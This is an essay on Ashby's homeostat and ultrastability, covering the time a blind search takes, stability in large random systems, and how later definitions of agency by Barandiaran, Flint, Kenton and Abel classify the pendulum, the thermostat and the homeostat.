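The homeostat, Ashby's demonstration machine, has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet turns from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three, and the currents it receives from them turn its magnet. Two controls on each connection set the direction of the current and the fraction that gets through. With some settings the four magnets settle in the centre and return there when pushed, while with others they swing away faster and faster.

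To make the machine ultrastable, Ashby let four rotary switches, one for each unit, take over from the hand controls. Each switch has 25 positions, so together they have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers, so he could not have picked settings that he knew would work. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves one step every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. At that rate, trying every combination would take between nine days and two weeks.

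In the simplest test, one unit fed its output back into itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. He reversed the polarity of the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet further from the centre. When the magnet passed its limit, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the polarity again, three settings failed and the fourth worked. If about half of the settings push the magnet in the right direction, chance alone would produce searches about this long.

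With two units, Ashby reversed the first magnet's effect on the second, and the machine's search ended at a setting that reversed the second magnet's effect on the first. Reversing both effects restores stability, by the same arithmetic as in the example of the cat and the fire.

A later test was more impressive, because Ashby had not thought of it until he had finished building the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

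Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. Either could in principle keep an aeroplane level if properly connected to the ailerons, the hinged flaps that make it roll. If the ailerons were connected backwards, the automatic pilot would increase any small roll and keep increasing it to the end. The homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but on reaching its critical state it would start changing its connections until, with luck, it found a setting that levelled the plane. It might not find one in time, because each trial takes two or three seconds.

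Ashby drew a similar comparison with an experiment by the neurobiologist Roger Sperry, who cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm and rejoined them the wrong way round. The arm's movements were badly coordinated at first but became essentially normal. Ashby argued that the cortex has the same problem whether the reversal is in the nerves, the muscles or a lever the monkey has to pull, since all of these are part of the cortex's environment.

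### Does this count as learning?

At the 1952 Macy conference on cybernetics, Julian Bigelow asked Ashby how the homeostat's random discovery of an equilibrium was comparable to learning. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby had credited the machine with only "rudimentary" learning, on the grounds that it behaves differently after an experience and that the later behaviour is better adapted. He also described how little it retains. Once the homeostat has adapted to a second environment, it has to adapt to the first again as if it had never been there, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

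Ashby argued that animals must contain step-functions. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, something must have changed overnight. It must also have stayed constant throughout each day, because the results were regular, so it behaves as a step-function. Ashby admitted that direct evidence of step-functions in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking", but suggested several places in nerve cells where they might occur.

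The argument works for sudden changes between regular ways of behaving, but not for a puppy that gets a little steadier on its legs every day, since a slowly drifting variable would explain this just as well. Ashby saw that the homeostat also fails to account for such gradual improvement, because it goes straight from complete failure to complete success. His definition of trial and error rules out gradual progress within a single search, since each trial differs from the last without improving on it. A system that could detect whether its last change had helped would need far fewer trials.

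### How long a blind search takes

The bigger difficulty is how long the search takes. Ashby supposed that each field has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that finding a field stable in one environment takes a second on average. Finding a single field that is stable in three environments would then take about a minute and a half, and finding one that is stable in twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

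By 1948, Ashby was listing random matrices of two to five variables for sampling in *Volume 10 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1947). For *Design for a Brain* he drew random whole numbers between −9 and 9, used them as the coefficients of a linear system, and tested whether it was stable. With two variables, the chance of stability is about 1/4, because the trace must be negative and the determinant positive, and each happens about half the time. If each variable is stable on its own, the trace is always negative and the chance rises to about 3/4. The chance seemed to be small in large systems, and Ashby recommended assuming that a large system is unstable until someone shows otherwise.

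Weintraub and Makridakis (1971) supported this in *On the synthesis of general systems*. They extended Ashby's analysis and found that a linear system's chance of stability falls exponentially as variables are added. The average number of trials in a blind search is one divided by that chance, so the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The number of connections also affects stability. Gardner (1968), in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, worked under Ashby's guidance at the University of Illinois and used a computer to test random systems in which every variable was stable on its own. Gardner varied the proportion of possible connections that were missing. To have a 75 per cent chance of stability, a system of three variables needed 37 per cent of its connections missing, one of six needed 74 per cent, and one of ten needed 83 per cent. With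 ten variables, the system changed abruptly from almost certainly unstable to almost certainly stable as the missing proportion rose past about 85 per cent.

The ecologist Robert May then studied the problem mathematically in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (2026) restates the result. Suppose that there are *n* variables, each of which damps its own deviations at the rate *d*. A proportion *C* of the possible connections exist, and their strengths average zero with standard deviation *σ*. When *n* is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

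*σ*√(*nC*) < *d*

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater. Doubling the number of variables therefore means halving the proportion of connections. For roughly the values Gardner used with ten variables, the formula requires about 92 per cent of the connections to be missing. This is fairly close to Gardner's 85 per cent, considering that ten is not a large number.

### Adapting in parts

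These results suggest a remedy, which is to have fewer connections. Ashby compared three ways in which *N* variables could become stable, if each has a probability *p* of doing so in any given second. For *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 1/2, his formulas give:

| How the variables become stable | Average wait | With 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/*p*ᴺ | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
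| One after another | *N*/*p* | about 33 minutes |
| Each independently | roughly 1/*p* | about 2 seconds |

The last formula is only approximate, since the slowest of a thousand independent variables would take about 11 seconds, but the error is small compared with the figure in the first row.

Adapting in parts also solves the other two problems. A system made of many small ultrastable systems can be partly adapted, like the puppy, and one part can keep its settings while another searches. Ashby cited an experiment in which a sea anemone learnt to refuse filter paper soaked in meat juice with one side of its mouth. The other side still accepted the paper until it was trained in the same way.

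But the calculation assumes that a part stays stable once it has become stable, even while the others change, and Ashby knew that a brain can't consist of wholly separate parts. The tongue has to keep out of the way of the teeth, so whether a movement of the tongue is right depends on what the teeth are doing. He thought the connections between parts must come and go. While a variable stays constant, it transmits no changes, so it separates the parts on either side of it. A learner driver who changes gear may find the car heading for the pavement, but with skill the driver can change gear without affecting the steering.

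How well this works depends on the environment. *Adaptation in the multistable system*, a chapter of the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*, distinguishes environments whose parts strongly affect one another from those whose parts do so only slightly. An animal can solve its problems separately only if the problems hardly affect one another. Ultrastability therefore explains adaptation to a loosely connected environment much better than to one in which everything affects everything else.

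### Who sets the limits

The homeostat finds its own connections, but Ashby chose the limits that its magnets must stay within. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener praised Ashby's idea of a purposeless random mechanism that seeks its own purpose by learning. If "purpose" means the limits, this description is wrong for the homeostat, which cannot change them.

Ashby showed how easily someone else could change a machine's goal. Suppose an ultrastable machine keeps its variables between 0 and 10, and an instrument feeds it the value 5*a* − 20, where *a* is some quantity in its surroundings that it can affect. The variables stay within limits only if *a* is between 4 and 6, so the machine searches until it finds behaviour that holds *a* near 5. If someone swaps the instrument for one that transmits 5*a* + 5, the same machine ends up holding *a* near 0. Ashby thought a sex hormone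 could act in a similar way, with a simple change in its level switching an animal to a different goal, even if the animal pursues that goal through complicated behaviour.

Ashby could also impose a goal by punishment. In one experiment with three units, he wanted the second magnet to move in the opposite direction to the first. He pushed the first, and if the second moved in the same direction, he forced the third past its limit, which made the switches move. After two punishments, the second magnet moved in the opposite direction. Wiener's remark fits this case better, because nobody had built a rule about opposite movements into the machine, although Ashby still chose the rule and was part of the circuit that enforced it.

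Ashby held that natural selection sets the limits of the essential variables in animals. The genes are too few to specify every connection in the brain, but he thought they could specify an ultrastable system, which needs only about six rules, including rules to provide step-functions and to place their critical states inside those limits. Such a system could evolve gradually. If a mutation produced a single step-function that jumped when the animal was in distress, the step-function would change behaviour only when the existing behaviour was failing, and this might slightly improve the animal's chance of survival. Further mutations could add more step-functions.

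### Goals that do not serve survival

Natural selection favours genes that spread, which do not always keep the individual alive. A male spider that gets eaten while mating may leave more offspring than one that stays away. Ashby noted in his journal in 1947 that the genes produce homeostasis (steady internal conditions), which in turn protects the genes. Selection can explain why the spider mates, but the behaviour does not keep its essential variables within limits, so it is not adaptive by the definition in *Design for a Brain*.

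Human beings are a harder case because some take vows of celibacy and some climb mountains that often kill climbers. Ashby could explain part of this by training. A circus seal learns to balance a ball, which is useless to seals, because its trainer rewards it, and people also learn to want things that other people reward.

A hunger striker is harder to explain this way. As the fast goes on, one essential variable after another leaves its normal range. According to Ashby's 1952 theory, this should make step-functions jump until the person does something else, such as eating. Many hunger strikers do give up, but some fast until they die. Ashby could say that the critical states of those who die are in the wrong place, like those of the girl who felt no pain. But unlike the girl, who had no such warning, hunger strikers feel hungry and know what will happen.

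Ashby's later work offers a better reply, because it separates having a goal from staying alive. He devoted the third part of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to regulation and control, and returned to the subject in "Setting Goals in Cybernetic Systems", which Conant (1981) reprinted in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*. In these works a goal is any named set of acceptable outcomes. Roger Conant and Ashby called this set *G* in a 1970 paper, and a regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcome inside *G*. For a mouse, *G* might contain every state in which the mouse is alive. For a hunger striker, it might contain every outcome in which the government gives way or the striker dies without having eaten.

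This deals with the counterexample by dropping the claim that every goal is a condition of survival, but it also loses part of the explanation. In 1952, Ashby could say that an animal's limits were where they were because ancestors with badly placed limits had died. Writing down a set *G* for the hunger striker does not explain why this person has that goal when most hungry people want to eat.

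## Whether stability is enough to make something an agent

Ashby chose the homeostat's limits, whereas a hunger striker's goal is the striker's own. Several later writers have held that stability is not enough to make something an agent, though they disagree about what else is needed. Applying their definitions to three of Ashby's examples, the pendulum, the thermostat and the homeostat, shows where they differ. The homeostat requires some inference because the writers do not discuss it.

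### Agents with ends of their own

In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the 1943 account of purpose confused serving a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it. If they rewired it to steer away from ships, it would be no worse off. An animal, by contrast, has needs, because it has to keep eating to stay alive.

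*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes a later essay in which Jonas contrasted a stone, which lasts by inertia, with an organism, which lasts only because it keeps doing something. In 1940 Ashby had inferred stability from persistence without distinguishing these two ways of lasting. The homeostat lasts as the stone does. It can be switched off for days and still work when switched on again, whereas a cat dies if its metabolism stops.

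Barandiaran and colleagues built a definition on this contrast. An agent must mark itself off as an individual, without relying on an observer to say where it ends. It must be the active source of its dealings with its environment, and it must regulate those dealings by norms of its own. They tried these conditions on several cases:

- When the sugar concentration in a cell evens out by passive osmosis, the cell may benefit, but its own organisation does not cause the change.
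- A Parkinson's tremor comes from the patient's own body but follows no norm.
- A kitten warmed by its mother stays within its viable range of temperature, but the mother does the work.
- A bacterium that swims towards food meets every condition, so it is an agent.

The cell and the kitten are counterexamples to the idea that stability is enough to make something an agent. The cell's concentration returns to balance after a disturbance, and the kitten and its mother together keep the kitten's temperature steady. In his definition of adaptation, Ashby attributes the stability to the whole system and does not identify which part produced it.

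It is difficult to say what makes one part the source. Supplying the energy is not the answer, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. (The 1943 paper classed a soaring bird as passive.) Statistical measures of influence do not settle it either, since a person diving off a cliff moves through the air much like a person falling off it. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as the diver does by jumping. If *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment, they write, in slightly simplified form:

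d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *p* stands for some of the conditions that determine *F* and *G*. The third equation breaks the symmetry, because the agent changes *p* and the environment typically does not.

These equations describe the homeostat rather well. If we treat one unit as the organism and another as its environment, *S* is the position of the organism's magnet, *p* is the setting of its switch, and *H* moves the switch when the magnet passes its limit. A thermostat changes the flow of gas but never changes how warmth affects the flow, so it has nothing corresponding to *p*.

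The homeostat does not meet the other conditions. In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its dealings with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Its norms are the conditions it needs to survive. The homeostat's relays and magnets are in equally good condition whether a search succeeds or fails. Keeping a water bath at 37°C does nothing to preserve the thermostat, and a pendulum does not maintain itself at all. None of the three is an agent by this definition.

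### A reply on Ashby's behalf

Ashby could accept most of this. Barandiaran and colleagues place his 1952 book in the tradition they work in, and they allow that "maintaining" a process may mean keeping it stable within some region of its states. In an animal, the essential variables already provide norms of the kind they want, because if blood glucose falls far enough, the cells that regulate it die. So the definition requires both stability and an arrangement in which regulation sustains, among other things, the processes that do the regulating. Ashby could add this arrangement to his account without mentioning purpose, because it is a fact about a circuit.

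Barandiaran would probably reject this reply. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), he opposes strict reductionism and holds that purposive systems, from the simplest protocell to human beings, require the concepts of norms, intentions and reasons.

The added arrangement also may not exclude every machine. Once someone has started a car with a weak battery, the engine turns the alternator, the alternator powers the spark and the fuel pump, and these keep the engine turning. Each process would stop without the others. If the engine is about to stall, the idle control lets in more air. This seems to meet the definition, but hardly anyone would call an idling car an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues do specify in a footnote that regulation must come from the system as a whole and not from a subsystem with a fixed norm. That requirement would exclude the idle control, as well as the homeostat's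 relays, but they admit that this feature of agency is still difficult to spell out.

The definition does not require an agent to be alive. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk uses the same three conditions to ask whether groups, or people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow norms that belong to a self-sustaining psychological or cultural form of life, and these norms may conflict with the body's needs. This helps account for the hunger striker, though a fast to the death remains a difficult case because the striker's commitment also ends at death.

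### Steady movement towards a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) does not mention Ashby, but its central definition, that of an optimizing system, is close to his idea of stability. Such a system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint notes that this is very nearly what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor.

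A ball in a valley qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Neither does a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. By the same reasoning, a pendulum qualifies only if it has friction. The thermostat and the homeostat both qualify.

The definition is stricter than Ashby's basic notion of stability, since it excludes the sphere that friction holds in place. It is closer to his "normal" stability.

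Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The ball and robot together can cope with more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, so they form a more robust optimizing system. By this measure, the homeostat falls somewhere between a thermostat and the robot, because it can recover from a reversed connection, which a thermostat cannot do.

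A common objection is that such definitions include things that plainly are not optimizing anything. The researcher Daniel Filan gave the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* explains that the example was aimed at definitions under which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal would be achieved less well without the system, or with its parts scrambled. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A molecule that gets out also has no tendency to return.

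Filan later pointed out that definitions of this kind also leave out some real optimizers. The idea comes from thought experiments in which a person seems responsible for an act even though they could not have done otherwise. A similar case would be a house with a backup thermostat that takes over if the main one fails. The main thermostat regulates the temperature while it is there, even though removing it would make no difference to the temperature. Flint's definition avoids this problem too, because it depends on what the whole system does after a disturbance, not on what would happen without one part.

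Looking at the whole system can leave it unclear which part is responsible for an outcome. Filan also asked whether a person's liver is optimizing their bank balance, since without a liver they would earn nothing. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the question of which part does the optimizing doesn't generally have an answer. This is reasonable for a liver, but if someone steals a car, we want to know which part of the system stole it.

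Flint meant the definition to cover more than agents. The essay counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. Flint suggested that something like agency may appear when a tiny change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as robust, as when someone alters a few memory registers in a robot. A thermostat comes close to this, because a small turn of the dial changes its target, while redirecting a ball in a valley usually takes a larger change.

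A review published with Flint's essay proposed adding learning instead. The reviewer held that an agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The homeostat can do this on a small scale, since it finds a setting that works without information about which connection someone has reversed.

### Acting differently if actions had different effects

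Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agency by a similar ability in *Discovering Agents*. They describe agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. They took the idea that reasons move an agent from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

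One of their examples is a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse can go left or right, but because of ice it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. The two chances then swap, and a mouse that has learnt about the ice will go left, while a clockwork mouse that always goes right will not change direction.

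Kenton and colleagues considered what happens if someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they likewise counted the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stays fixed after training. A pendulum is not an agent either, because if gravity reversed, nothing in the pendulum would change to keep the bob at its old resting point.

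They also cited Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* for the view that an agent adapts its behaviour to achieve an objective, and said their definition could be read as an elaboration of that view. Ashby had in effect run their test on the homeostat when he reversed its connections.

The homeostat adapts its policy by the standard Kenton and colleagues use, even though it only tries settings from a random table. They compare the rules a system has after its learning has settled down, and they allow the mouse to learn by repeated trials. The homeostat's switch can come to rest only on settings that push the magnet back towards the centre, and reversing the polarity makes those same settings push it away. The setting on which the search ends therefore depends on the polarity, even though the order of the trials does not. A machine that jumped to a random setting after every reversal and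 stayed there, whatever its effect on the magnet, would change its policy without adapting it.

The homeostat adapts crudely. If someone weakened a connection so that the magnets took ten times as long to return, no magnet would pass its limit, so the switches would not move. This behavior is still consistent with an objective that distinguishes only between inside and outside the limits.

However, the switches have to count as part of the machine, because when the hand controls are in use, the homeostat cannot correct a reversed connection, and neither can a thermostat. The switches do the job that Kenton and colleagues assign to the thermostat's designers.

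This definition and the one in "Defining Agency" can each include systems that the other excludes, and stability alone is not enough to choose between them. The homeostat changes its policy but does not sustain itself. A bacterium sustains itself, but if someone reversed the effect of its swimming movements, it might well keep responding in the old way until it starved. Its descendants might evolve the opposite response, in which case the agent would be the bacterium together with natural selection.

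Kenton and colleagues' method also depends on how one describes the system. It separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism variables", which determine how the ordinary variables affect one another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The homeostat's switch settings could be treated as mechanism variables or as ordinary variables in the machine's state. Ashby described this same choice between recording the step-functions and leaving them out.

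### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, accept this kind of dependence and extend it to every part of agency. They start from the conditions in "Defining Agency", which they split into four, and argue that judging any of them requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the set of choices a reference frame:

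- **The boundary.** They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which an observer may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. This is much like Ashby's mechanic with an artificial arm.
- **The source of action.** This depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues had themselves acknowledged.
- **The goal.** One can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so an observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
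- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues, who do not cite Ashby, hold that asking whether a thermostat is an agent makes sense only once someone has chosen a frame.

| Definition | Pendulum | Thermostat | Homeostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues: agent | No | No | No |
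| Flint: optimizing system, not necessarily an agent | Yes, if it has friction | Yes | Yes, and more robust |
| Kenton and colleagues: agent | No | Only together with its creation process | Yes, if the switches are part of it |
| Abel and colleagues: agent | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

They conclude that the agency of *any* system is relative to a frame, which is stronger than their argument supports. Their claim about the source of action is only that two plausible frames sometimes give different results, and their claim about adaptation covers only "many" systems. This allows for systems that are classified the same way in every plausible frame, and a person looking for a lost key may be one.

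They also combine a choice about how to describe the system (whether the stick is part of the person) with a choice about what the word "adaptation" means (whether a change of output is enough). Most words, including "planet", would be frame-dependent in the second sense, so that kind of frame-dependence tells us little about agency in particular.

In Ashby's account, the dependence on the observer is of the first kind. The observer chooses the list of variables, but whether that list is state-determined depends on the system. Experiments can limit the choice of goals in a similar way. Abel and colleagues mention that behaviour without intervention leaves a system's goals undetermined. If a room is at 20°C, opening a window will help to show whether something is keeping it there. Abel and colleagues say it is still unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One possibility,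 which they take from Dennett, is to prefer frames that make a system's behaviour predictable. This is close to Ashby's preference for state-determined lists.

Barandiaran and colleagues object to letting an observer draw the boundary. If an agent is an individual only because an observer has marked it off, they argue, then that observer needs another observer to mark it off, and so on forever. But this regress starts only if something must be recognised as an individual before it can draw a boundary. A computer reading the dials on Ashby's two pendulums could find the state-determined lists without anyone having decided where the computer ends. To support their objection, they need a boundary that every competent observer would find, and they try to provide one with their network of mutually dependent processes. In a bacterium the boundary is fairly clear, because the membrane and the reactions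 inside it keep each other going. It is much less clear for habits or social groups, which the definition is also meant to cover.
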